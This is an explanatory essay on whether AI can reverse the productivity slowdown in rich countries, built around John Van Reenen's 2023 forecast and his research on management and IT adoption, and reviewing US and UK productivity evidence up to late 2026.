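# John Van Reenen on whether AI can reverse the productivity slowdown

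## The productivity slowdown and Van Reenen's forecast for AI

John Van Reenen is an economist at the London School of Economics (LSE) who studies how innovation and management affect the productivity of firms and countries. Productivity growth in rich countries has been weak since about the financial crisis of 2008, and people most often name artificial intelligence as a possible way to reverse this. Van Reenen thinks AI could raise productivity growth, but he expects the gains to come slowly because firms usually have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. From 2024 he advised Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the UK finance minister), which gave him a direct way to influence British policy. He has said little about AI itself, mostly in a 2023 interview, two survey votes and a short passage in a 2026 blog post. The rest of the case for his forecast comes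 from his research on earlier technologies.

### Productivity and pay

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. For a country, statisticians divide gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, by the total hours people work. Some series divide by the number of workers or jobs instead, which gives a different growth rate whenever the average working week changes. Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs, capital as well as labour, so it rises only when an economy gets more out of the same people, buildings and machines. Van Reenen explained both measures in a 2020 podcast for Nesta, a British innovation foundation.

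A standard sum connects them:

*growth of output per hour = growth of total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)*

Suppose output per hour grows by 2% a year, capital per hour grows by 1.5%, and capital earns a third of national income. The extra capital then accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the growth, and total factor productivity for the other 1.5. Van Reenen thinks total factor productivity has historically accounted for most growth. In a 2023 podcast interview for the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), he told Tim Phillips that growth comes much more from learning to do things differently than from adding people, machines and buildings. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) at the International Monetary Fund attribute Britain's recent slowdown mainly to weaker growth of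 total factor productivity. If they are right, a new technology is at least the right kind of remedy, because it can change how things are done.

Average pay per hour equals output per hour multiplied by the share of output that goes to workers. Employers can raise pay for a while by giving workers a larger share, but that share cannot exceed 100%, while output per hour has no such limit. Over several decades, most of any rise in real pay therefore has to come from productivity. Van Reenen told Nesta that if wages rise and the economy does not grow, inflation eventually follows. He said there is a consensus among economists that productivity and pay are linked in the long run, though the fit is imperfect. He saw no comparable link between productivity and inequality. In the 25 years after the Second World War, many countries combined healthy productivity growth with stable or falling inequality,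 while in the US and the UK since 1980, inequality has risen as productivity has grown.

### How large the slowdown is

Van Reenen told CEPR that UK labour productivity grew by about 2.5% a year in the dozen years before the financial crisis and by about 0.5% a year in the dozen years after it, excluding the pandemic.

A difference of two percentage points in annual productivity growth compounds over time. Over twelve years, growth of 2.5% a year multiplies output per hour by about 1.34 (1.025 to the power of 12), while growth of 0.5% multiplies it by about 1.06. An economy on the faster path therefore ends the period about 27% more productive than it would have been on the slower one. If workers' share of output is the same on both paths, their hourly pay is also about 27% higher.

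| Annual growth of output per hour | Rise after 12 years | Years needed to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Van Reenen's figure before the crisis) | 34% | 28 |
| 1.0% (revised official figure, 2007–2019) | 13% | 70 |
| 0.5% (Van Reenen's figure after the crisis) | 6% | 139 |

The middle row is there because the official data have changed since he spoke. His 0.5% matched the headline statistics of the time. In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a new method, which became its headline measure in November. For many years the ONS had relied on asking people in the Labour Force Survey, a household survey, how long they had worked. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, explains that the answers increasingly overstated average hours, and so understated growth in output per hour. The new method also uses employers' reports and administrative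 records, and explicitly adjusts for holidays, sickness and overtime.

On the new basis, Britain produced the same output in fewer hours. In the Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026), Hannah Slaughter and Simon Pittaway estimate that output per hour grew by 1.0% a year between 2007 and 2019, double the earlier estimate. Taylor gives 1.3% a year for 2009 to 2019, up from 0.7%. The two rates differ because they start in different years, and together they imply that output per hour fell by about 1% during the recession. Using 1.0% instead of 0.5% reduces the shortfall in the worked example from 27% to about 19%.

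Van Reenen's figure of 2.5% for the years before the crisis is harder to confirm. The ONS's *Component approach to measuring labour productivity, UK* reports that output per job grew by 1.7% a year between 1997 and 2007 on the new method and 1.9% on the old one. Average hours were falling at the time, so output per hour must have grown faster than output per job, but 2.5% still looks high. His own later wording suggests a lower figure. In *Budget 2026*, an article from October 2026, Van Reenen (2026) accepts the revision and describes growth since the crisis as still about half of the pre-crisis average. If the pre-crisis rate was 2% and the rate since has been 1%, the twelve-year shortfall is only about 13%.

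The slowdown is real, but probably a good deal smaller than the figures in the 2023 interview suggest. Van Reenen partly anticipated this in 2020, when he told Nesta that working hours were hard to measure, particularly with the gig economy and home working, and that mismeasurement probably explained a small part of the British problem. If we accept his 2.5% figure, the revision cuts the two-point slowdown by half a point, or a quarter. It doesn't raise living standards, because output and incomes haven't changed.

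Slaughter and Pittaway find that the revision also moves the UK from the second-worst growth rate in the G7 between 2007 and 2019 to the second-best. Yet output per hour is 10% higher in France and 20% higher in Germany than in the UK, so much of the British deficit must predate the crisis, as Van Reenen had also argued in 2020. AI may not fix that part of the problem, because French and German firms can buy the same software. Britain would close the gap only by using it better or sooner than they do.

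The United States also slowed down, after much stronger growth. Van Reenen told Nesta that American productivity growth roughly doubled between 1995 and 2003, and he linked much of the boom to the production and use of information technology. Productivity growth in US businesses outside farming then fell back to about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. It was 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The American boom is an ambiguous precedent for AI, because a digital technology raised growth in a very large economy but the effect faded within about a decade.

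### The 2023 forecast

In the CEPR interview, Phillips asked Van Reenen whether AI could realistically end the slowdown in the near future. Van Reenen said that economists were at the "wild west stage" and doing a lot of guesswork, though they could learn something from the history of other technologies and from older forms of AI. He thought AI had a lot of promise, but a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people can use and improve in most industries, usually takes a long time to show up in productivity. Electricity took decades, and his best guess was that AI would be similar. He said that if he were Chancellor, he "wouldn't be banking on it to rescue us" over the next five years, but added that he might be wrong and that things might be different this time.

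The five years end in 2028. Van Reenen attached no number to the forecast and framed it as advice about what a finance minister should rely on, which is a weaker claim than a prediction that nothing will happen. A Chancellor who plans spending around growth that fails to arrive has to borrow more or make hurried cuts, while one who gets unexpected growth has a much easier job. The advice could therefore be sound even if there were a fair chance of a boost by 2028. A modest gain from AI before then would not refute it, but a large one would if researchers could trace it to AI rather than to other changes in those years.

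Phillips then asked whether industrial robots were a good comparison. Van Reenen thought not. Robots work mostly in manufacturing and replace routine manual tasks, such as welding on a car line, filling bottles, and moving goods around a warehouse. AI can help wherever people use their intelligence, which covers most jobs, including skilled tasks that robots did not do. He mentioned assembling a legal brief from a database, writing code, and gathering material for a scientific article. When he tried the last of these himself, ChatGPT's list of his papers included several he had not written.

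The size of a technology's eventual effect depends heavily on how much of the economy it reaches. In an invented example, a technology that raises productivity by 20% in industries that make up a tenth of the economy raises national output per hour by about 2%. If it did the same in half of the economy, the rise would be 10%. But breadth does little to speed up the effect and may even slow it, because law firms, hospitals and software companies each have to find out separately what the technology is good for. Van Reenen can therefore believe that AI will reach much further than robots did and still advise a Chancellor not to wait for it.

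### His votes in the Clark Center surveys

The Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks panels of leading economists whether they agree with a statement, and how confident they are on a scale from 1 to 10. Its first European survey on AI and growth, *AI and Productivity Growth*, is undated, but it belongs to the early period of large language models, as one panellist remarked that experience with them so far was not very encouraging. The first statement was that use of AI over the next ten years would substantially increase the growth of real income per person in the US and Western Europe over the following two decades. The second was that the effect would be substantially bigger than that of the internet over the previous two decades. Van Reenen voted "Uncertain" on both, each time with a confidence of 5, and left no comment.

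Most of the panel was equally reluctant. Of the 39 economists who voted on the first statement, 21 were uncertain, 17 agreed or strongly agreed, and one, Nicholas Bloom of Stanford, strongly disagreed. Bloom, Van Reenen's former doctoral student and longtime co-author on management, gave his answer the maximum confidence, arguing that growth had been slowing since the 1950s despite many amazing inventions and that ten years was far too short for any big invention to change GDP. On the comparison with the internet, 31 of the 39 were uncertain, including Bloom.

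In the interview, Van Reenen told CEPR not to expect much within five years. The survey asked about a period ending some thirty years ahead, and his vote did not commit him either way. His caution in 2023 was therefore partly about whether a large effect would come at all, as well as when.

In late 2025 the Center asked the narrower question of whether adopting AI would substantially raise income growth over the next ten years. Van Reenen is not on the Center's list of panel members for that survey, so there is no later vote to compare with his earlier one. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that, weighted by confidence, 44% of the European answers agreed, 50% were uncertain and 6% disagreed. Ricardo Reis, a colleague of Van Reenen's at LSE, commented that the available evidence suggested productivity growth would be 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points higher, with very wide margins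 of error. Britain needs about 1.5 points to get from 1.0% back to 2.5%, so Reis's range would supply between two fifths and nearly nine tenths of the increase.

### In government and since

When Labour took office in July 2024, Van Reenen became chair of Chancellor Rachel Reeves's Council of Economic Advisers. He later went back to his LSE chair, and on 1 September 2025 the government announced a new part-time role for him in *Chancellor appoints growth adviser* (2025). He would work one day a week, unpaid, and report directly to Reeves for 12 months, with a possible extension. John Healey replaced Reeves in the summer of 2026, before the 12 months were up. The Institute for Government's *John Healey's speech* (2026) describes the change as more continuity than break. By August, the Spectator was calling Van Reenen a "former Reeves advisor", which may refer only to her departure. There seems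 to be no public notice that Healey renewed the post.

Van Reenen appears to have said very little about AI in public during these two years. His clearest statement is *A more productive economy is being delivered under this Labour government* (Van Reenen, 2026), a post for an LSE blog published in May 2026, when he was still advising Reeves. He calculated that output per worker had grown 1.6% a year since Labour's election, against less than 0.3% a year over the previous decade. He credited government policy with part of the improvement, but conceded that policies take time to work and that Britain "might be witnessing the first macro-economic flowers of the AI boom", as the US already seemed to be. He thought the country was well placed to benefit because it exports so many knowledge-intensive services, such as finance, law and consulting.

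This remark, made about halfway through the five years, is more hopeful than his tone in 2023, but the "might" and the "first" mean it is hardly a reversal. It also calls for some caution because he was defending the record of the minister he advised, although that would have tempted him to credit policy and leave AI out. Other economists have treated the remark as a hypothesis worth testing. Aubrey (2026), in *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics?*, calls it a hunch and finds it plausible, chiefly because of the growth of data centres. The Resolution Foundation thinks it is probably too early to credit AI, since only about one in twenty British firms reports using it extensively.

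## Why he expects a delay: reorganisation, skills and management

Van Reenen's evidence for a delay comes from economic history and from his own research on computers and management, much of it with Bloom and with Raffaella Sadun of Harvard, another of his former students.

### From a new technology to higher productivity

Firms tend to begin by fitting a new technology into their old routines, which does little for them. Van Reenen told Nesta that "plonking the new technology into your existing system" isn't enough. A firm often has to hire people with new skills, retrain others and redesign the work. It may also have to let front-line staff make more decisions, because a new technology creates uncertainty that senior managers can't resolve from a distance. Economists call this spending on skills, reorganisation, data and equipment complementary investment. A firm's productivity rises once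 this investment is in place, and national productivity figures rise only when many firms have made it.

Electricity is his main example. He told CEPR that it arrived in about the 1880s and took another 20 to 40 years to affect productivity, because people first had to work out uses such as well-lit factories that ran around the clock and Henry Ford's production lines. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, write that the first factories to adopt electricity mostly wanted cheaper power and kept a single central source for the whole building. The big gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in whatever order suited the work. That layout looks obvious now, but it took up to thirty years to become common. Electricity itself also spread slowly, and at least half of American factories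 had none until 1919. American productivity growth sped up between 1915 and 1924, though the petrol engine was spreading in the same years and explains some of the increase.

Van Reenen saw a modern version of the problem when he spent a year working in Britain's National Health Service in the 2000s. The service was pushing hard to use more information technology (IT), and he thought the results were very disappointing. He attributed this partly to the quality of management and partly to how little freedom many NHS organisations had to change. This is his own recollection of a single, unusual employer, but research on private firms is consistent with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the productivity benefit of a firm's IT spending was small after one year and peaked after about seven. They add that firms installing large planning systems almost always spend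 several times more on training and redesigning processes than on the hardware and software. If AI follows the same schedule, a firm that began investing seriously in it in 2023 would see its largest gains in about 2030, two years after Van Reenen's five-year forecast ends.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse before it looks better. Statisticians count the hours that people spend redesigning a business, but they mostly don't count the new methods as something the business has produced. Take an invented firm with 100 workers, ten of whom spend a year working out how to use a new technology:

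| | Before | During reorganisation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers serving customers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers redesigning the business | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Output that statisticians count | £10m | £9m | £11m |
| Value of the new methods created that year | £0 | £1m | £0 |
| Measured output per worker | £100,000 | £90,000 | £110,000 |
| Output per worker with the new methods included | £100,000 | £100,000 | £110,000 |

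Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 22%, while true productivity holds steady and then rises by 10%. A graph of the measured figures looks roughly like a letter J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the general rule that official figures understate total factor productivity growth when this unrecorded capital is growing faster than output, and overstate it when the capital is growing more slowly.

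Under the J-curve, weak productivity figures in the first years of AI wouldn't show whether the technology was succeeding or failing, because a useless technology that absorbed a lot of staff time would produce the same dip as a useful one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves point to evidence that most firms' attempts to transform on this scale fail. Researchers need to look inside firms to tell whether the technology is useful.

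### Why American firms gained more from computers

Van Reenen's most important contribution here is *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012), which examines why US productivity growth overtook Europe's after 1995. From 1980 to 1995, output per hour grew by 1.3% a year in the US and 2.3% in Europe. From 1995 to 2006, it grew by 2.2% a year in the US and 1.4% in Europe. Productivity growth had risen about as much among European makers of computers and semiconductors as among American ones. Europe fell behind in industries that use computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale, even though its firms could buy the same equipment at similar prices.

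America might be a better place to use computers because it has tougher competition, lighter regulation and a larger market, or American firms might be managed in a way that suits computers. Bloom and colleagues separated these explanations by studying American-owned sites in Europe, which operate under European conditions but may bring American management.

They began with official data on more than 11,000 British shops, factories and offices between 1995 and 2003. About 8% belonged to American multinationals and 31% to multinationals from elsewhere. The other multinationals are the fairest comparison, because multinationals of any nationality tend to be larger and more productive than domestic firms. In the industries that use IT heavily, 10% more IT capital per worker went with about 0.5% more output per worker at American-owned sites, and only about 0.1% more at the others. They tracked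 the same sites over time, so a permanent advantage such as a good location can't explain the results. The American advantage showed up only in the industries behind the American boom, and American owners didn't get noticeably more out of materials or other kinds of capital.

To check whether American companies had simply bought British sites that already used computers well, the economists looked at sites that changed hands. Before the takeover, the sites that Americans later bought got no more from IT than the sites that other firms bought. They got more after the takeover, but only in the second and third years. Bloom and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the new owners needed to reorganise.

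The takeover result is the closest Van Reenen's research comes to observing the delay directly. It isn't very secure, because the economists had only 261 observations from before the takeovers, and a change this large would turn up by chance almost one time in ten. The delay was also only two or three years, much shorter than the decades electricity took. The American owners could copy a way of working they already used at home, whereas factory managers in 1900 had to invent one. Firms adopting AI are probably closer to the position of those factory managers, because there are few proven examples to copy yet.

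### Measuring management

To find out what the American owners were changing, the economists measured management with what is now the World Management Survey, which Bloom and Van Reenen had developed. Interviewers telephone managers, ask 18 questions about operations, monitoring, targets and people management, and score each answer from 1 to 5. The questions are open, such as "can you tell me how you promote your employees?", and the interviewer keeps asking for examples until it is clear what the firm does. The managers don't know they are being scored, and the interviewers don't know how well the firm is performing. According to the World Management Survey's *Original Papers*, firms with higher scores tend to have higher productivity, higher profits and better odds of survival.

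For the IT study, Bloom and colleagues used the four questions on how firms hire, promote, reward and deal with poor performers. American firms scored more than half a standard deviation above firms elsewhere, and their European subsidiaries also scored well. Bloom and colleagues then matched the scores to computer use and accounts at 720 firms in seven European countries. American-owned firms again got more from their computers. But when the economists allowed the return on computers to vary with the people-management score, the American advantage shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent benefit of American ownership was therefore associated with a style of management that European firms could in principle adopt. Differences in the share of graduates didn't explain that benefit.

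The paper also estimates how much this mattered for whole economies. IT capital per hour was growing by about 22% a year in both the US and Europe. Multiplying this by the extra American return of 0.037 gives 0.8 percentage points of additional productivity growth a year in IT-intensive industries. Those industries employ about half of all workers, so the national effect is 0.4 points, about half of the gap between American and European growth, which was at least 0.8 points. The whole American advantage in IT therefore explains about half of the gap. If management accounts for only a little over half of that advantage, as a cautious reading of the European data suggests, it explains closer to a quarter.

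American firms' strength in management probably predates 1995. Bloom and colleagues quote a Marshall Plan mission that was already praising it in 1947. They argue that the boom came when IT prices began to fall faster, which made this strength much more valuable, and that the boom may have ended because prices fell more slowly after 2005. They also predicted that American firms could pull ahead again if technology began changing rapidly again.

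Van Reenen told Nesta that management accounts for about a third of the unexplained differences in productivity between countries (those in total factor productivity), and for about 40–45% of the UK's gap with the US. He warned that the exact numbers are very uncertain. The shares are meaningful only if good management causes high productivity, and the causation could run the other way, since a successful firm can afford better managers.

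A randomised trial in India provides the best evidence that management itself affects productivity. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013), who did not include Van Reenen, gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants at large textile firms near Mumbai and compared them with plants that received only a short diagnosis. Productivity in the plants that got the full programme rose by 17% within a year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Because the plants were chosen at random, pre-existing differences between them are unlikely to explain the gain.

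The trial covered only about twenty plants, many of which had started from a low standard, so a well-run British firm should expect a much smaller gain. It also varied only management, not technology, so it can't confirm that good management makes computers or AI more worthwhile. These firms improved within a year once somebody showed them how, which complicates the case for a long delay. It suggests that much of the usual delay comes from firms not knowing what to change, or not believing that it would help.

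### Low productivity and slowing productivity

A country can have poor management for fifty years without its productivity growth slowing. Bad management may therefore explain why British productivity is low, but not why its growth fell after 2008. Van Reenen raised this problem in the Nesta interview, and conceded that nobody has good measures of how management has changed over time in different countries.

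His tentative answer was that management matters more when there is a lot of new technology to absorb. A badly run firm loses little when every firm uses the same old methods, but it falls behind when better-run competitors start using new technology, so the gap can widen even if its management gets no worse. He called this "speculation" because the evidence came from the computers of the 1980s and 1990s, not from recent technologies.

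The timing of the British slowdown doesn't fit this argument very well. Weak management should have done the most damage when computers were spreading fastest, yet on Van Reenen's figure of 2.5% a year, Britain grew at least as fast as the US in the dozen years before the crisis. The US then slowed down too, despite its better management. The argument is more persuasive about why Britain might be slow to benefit from AI than about why it slowed down after 2008.

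### Whether the pattern holds for AI

If Van Reenen is right, well-managed firms should be adopting AI sooner and getting more out of it. The evidence on adoption is fairly good. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, used an official survey that asked British firms about their management in 2020 and their use of AI in 2023. Of the 1,292 firms they studied, about a third used AI and the rest considered it applicable but had not yet tried it. A firm with a management score one standard deviation above the average was about four percentage points more likely to use AI, after allowing for its size, age, industry, region and productivity.

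Since the management scores came first, AI can't have produced them. But an ambitious owner might explain both good management and early use of AI. Coyle and colleagues reply that such an owner would probably buy other technology as well, but management scores did not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. The scores did predict the use of cloud computing, but less than half as strongly as they predicted the use of AI. Coyle and colleagues accept that AI may stand out only because it was much newer than the other technologies. Management and the other characteristics together also account for only about 2% of the variation in which firms used AI, so many well-run firms were not using it and many mediocre ones were.

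The details only partly fit the earlier research. Firms that tracked more performance indicators and set clearer targets were more likely to use AI, while practices for promoting and training staff made no clear difference. *Americans Do IT Better*, by contrast, found that people management mattered most. The results may be compatible, because the British study measured which firms adopt a technology and the earlier one measured which firms profit from it. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites develop products were more likely to use AI, which fits Van Reenen's point about giving the front line more power.

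In *Mind the Gap*, a study for the Brookings Institution, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared AI use in the US and six European countries. In surveys from early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, against 32% of European workers. The European rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. Just over half of the transatlantic gap reflects differences in the mix of workers and firms, especially in occupation, industry and firm size. Workers used AI more in countries with higher scores in the World Management Survey and, even within the same country, when their employers managed people more actively.

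Employers' attitudes were closely related to the rest of the gap. In Bick and colleagues' figures, 48% of American workers said that their employer encouraged them to use AI, compared with 24% in France and Italy. Encouragement and the mix of workers and firms together account statistically for about 90% of the gap. This does not establish that encouragement causes use, because an employer may start encouraging AI after seeing staff use it successfully. AI training, by contrast, did not predict use. That finding fits poorly with an account that stresses retraining, although training might still help people use AI well once they have adopted it.

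Legal barriers, as well as management, slow Europe down. In *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"*, Demirer (2026) noted that American shops adopted barcodes and scanners four to six years before European ones, and management may well have been part of the reason. But he also pointed out that driverless taxis were in commercial service in the US by 2020, while Germany authorised them only in 2025, a legal delay that better managers couldn't have fixed.

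Evidence that AI is already raising productivity is more tentative. Bick and colleagues calculate from workers' own estimates that AI saves 2.3% of all working time in the US and between 1.0% and 1.8% in the European countries. Saved time raises output per hour only if people use it to produce more or go home earlier, and many firms would have to reorganise work to ensure that. Bick and colleagues also compared industries, and found that AI adoption ten percentage points higher was associated with two to five points more total productivity growth in Europe over the years to 2024, and about three points more in the US between 2022 and 2025.

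In Europe, the industries that now use AI most had no clear lead between 2015 and 2019, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because fast-growing industries were readier to try AI. But other changes could have favoured the same industries later, such as the shift to home working during the pandemic, and the American comparison covers only 18 broad industries. Bick and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. If later data confirm the pattern, AI will have begun to affect productivity within a few years of its wide release, far sooner than electricity did.

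Neither study shows that well-managed firms get a higher return from AI, the result that would match Van Reenen's work on computers. Bick and colleagues call for experiments with firms' AI investments. To test his argument directly, researchers could give some firms AI tools alone and others the same tools with help in reorganising, and compare their gains.

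## Whether AI will arrive faster than earlier technologies

Van Reenen's five-year forecast has about two years left. Since he made it, AI has spread much faster than electricity did and has become far more capable, but most firms have yet to notice a gain in productivity. Productivity growth has picked up in the US and the UK, and economists disagree about how much of that comes from AI.

### Why the delay could be short

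Unlike a factory switching to electricity, a firm adopting AI can use the computers and internet connection it already has, and its staff can type requests in ordinary English. A firm that subscribed to an AI service in 2023 now has a much better one without having installed any new equipment.

Workers took up AI quickly. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites a Gallup survey in which half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch, though only 13% used it every day. Estimates of the share of firms using AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau put it at about 17% in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. Baily and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is that McKinsey's respondents are mostly large corporations, while the Census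 Bureau's are mostly small firms.

AI has also improved since 2023, when a chatbot that Van Reenen tried listed papers he had never written. By late 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This weakens the comparison with electricity. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but an agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, which may make some of the complementary investment cheaper. Managers would still have to decide who checks an agent's work and what the people who used to do that work should do instead.

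### What executives report

Firms nevertheless seem to be adapting slowly. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Nicholas Bloom is a co-author, but Van Reenen is not. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. Yet 89% of executives said it had not changed their firm's productivity (sales per employee) over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

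They expected more over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4%, output rising 0.8% and employment falling 0.7%. The productivity gain works out at a little under half a percentage point a year. On the figures Van Reenen gave in 2023, Britain lost two points a year after the financial crisis, so this gain would restore less than a quarter of the loss, or just under a third on the revised official figures. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25%, or about three quarters of a point a year.

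Nearly half of the expected gain comes from employing fewer people. A firm that cuts staff while maintaining its sales immediately becomes more productive, but the country gains little until those people find other work.

The executives' forecast may prove too low, because they may miss small effects and they answered before the more capable agents of 2026 appeared. Their forecast and Van Reenen's both run to about the end of 2028, and neither he nor the executives expect a large boost from AI by then.

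A European study suggests that AI could bring gains faster. Imas (2026) describes the study, by Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and others, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of research up to March 2026. Using data on more than 12,000 firms between 2019 and 2024, the researchers estimate that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average. Each extra percentage point of spending on training added 5.9 points to the gain, and each extra point on software and data added 2.4. This fits Van Reenen's emphasis on complementary investment, but it also implies that such investment can produce gains within a few years. Much of the period came before ChatGPT, so the result may not apply to today's AI.

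### The dispute over American productivity

US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since the middle of 2022. Chad Syverson, one of the economists who developed the J-curve, gives these figures in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Growth then reached an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1%.

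Syverson's co-author Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI's effect is already visible. According to Imas, Brynjolfsson pointed out in early 2026 that official statisticians had cut their estimate of American jobs growth by about 403,000 while GDP held up, so fewer workers had produced the output than first estimated. Jason Furman, an economist who had been sceptical, came round to this view. He calculated that productivity had grown by 2.8% over the latest year and by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, the best run since 1973 apart from the dotcom boom.

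These figures show that productivity sped up, but not why. Syverson notes that the acceleration began while AI investment was still tiny. It started in mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic ended, which could have raised productivity without AI. Syverson thinks AI may be contributing by now.

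Syverson also compared industries and found that those using more AI tended to show a bigger improvement, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. It was weak largely because retail improved a lot while using little AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong, though Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient industry is statistically risky.

Annual growth has also fallen from Furman's 2.8% to 2.1%, even as AI has improved and more people have used it. This is only mild evidence against Brynjolfsson's reading, because annual rates are noisy and the J-curve could be holding them down.

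Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks AI will struggle to match even the brief computer boom. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. On that measure, productivity grew by just 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. He blames a "verification tax". AI's errors can look plausible, so an expert has to check its work, which uses up much of the time saved. His example is Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, which filed a court motion containing AI-generated errors that opposing counsel caught.

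Some of Frey's evidence is dated. He relies on a trial in which AI made experienced software developers 19% slower, but it involved 16 people using the tools of early 2025. Imas also reports on three larger company trials, with nearly 5,000 developers in total, in which those with AI completed about 26% more code changes. However, software is an easy case for AI because programmers can test whether the code works. Frey's argument is stronger in law or medicine, where errors are harder to spot and someone has to take responsibility for them. He was still sceptical in November 2026, when Partridge (2026), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, quoted him telling readers not to expect miracles.

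Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate and colleague of Van Reenen's at LSE, focuses instead on jobs that AI barely affects, such as nursing and hospitality. He told Bloomberg that these may make up as many as 40% of British jobs and that he doubted AI would match the computer boom, according to ThePrint's *AI won’t revive rapid productivity growth, Nobel economist Christopher Pissarides warns* (2026). If every job produced the same amount, annual productivity growth in the other 60% would have to rise by 2.5 percentage points to raise the national rate by 1.5 points. That would be fast by historical standards. The required increase is probably smaller, because finance and other industries exposed to AI produce more per worker than hospitality does.

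Pissarides concluded that the days of fast productivity growth are over "whatever we do". Van Reenen has never made so strong a claim, and his remark in May 2026 that the US already seemed to be having an AI boom puts his view closer to Brynjolfsson's.

### What the British figures show

McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that British output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Van Reenen gave the same rate for the years before the crisis. But annual growth had been only 1.5% to 1.7% in each of the three previous quarters. Output per hour has risen by 8.8% since 2019, or about 1.2% a year, slightly slower than in the decade before.

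Van Reenen has spent part of the past year working on how to measure the recovery. In *UK national productivity trends*, Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026) estimate from payroll records that output per worker rose by 2.8% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with 0.3% using the household survey. He told the Spectator that "a chunk of this appears to be real" and that job losses in low-paid work were not the main explanation.

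In *The boom in the denominator*, Du (2026) accepts that measured productivity has improved but doubts that firms have become better at what they do. Over the two years to mid-2026, GDP grew by 1.3% a year, more slowly than the 2.0% of 2016 to 2019. Productivity rose faster mainly because total hours had almost stopped growing. AI could explain this only if it were replacing labour, and few British businesses say that it is. Milliken (2026) reports in *UK productivity showing sustained improvement, economists say* that Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics told Reuters the exceptions were a few roles such as junior software developer. Du's objection applies less to the latest figures, since output grew by 2.0% over the year to the third quarter and hours fell by 0.5%.

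The mix of industries also fits the AI explanation poorly. The Week's *What’s driving the UK’s hidden ‘productivity boom’?* reports that the Financial Times found some of the largest improvements in accommodation, wholesale and retail, which are not leading users of AI.

The most careful look at AI's role is *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, a post by Bank of England economist Sandra Batten on the bank's staff blog. She compares each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2023–25 with its contribution in 2010–19. She expected any effect to appear first in the industries that supply AI, because computer makers led the earlier technology boom. The contribution from computer programming and consultancy rose from 0.01 to 0.10 percentage points a year, and that from information services rose from slightly negative to 0.06. Together, their contributions rose by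 at least 0.15 points, about a tenth of the increase Britain needs to return to 2.5% growth, though these industries also do much work unrelated to AI.

Batten found that, across all industries, heavier use of AI went with a larger improvement. Differences in AI use accounted for only about 10% of the variation, and a link this strong would turn up by chance about one time in fifteen. Finance uses a lot of AI but dragged productivity down. Batten calls the link tentative and doesn't claim that AI caused the improvement. The result is about what we would expect if AI had begun to help a little, but it is also compatible with no effect.

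### How large a boost economists expect

Forecasts differ widely even when economists use the same method. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* (2026) compares two well-known papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both multiply the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average cost saving on that work. For example, if AI cut the cost of 5% of all work by 15%, total factor productivity would rise by 0.75%. Acemoglu's assumptions give a rise of no more than about 0.7% over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is about 0.7% every year. The inputs are mostly guesses, particularly the share of work for which firms will find AI worth using.

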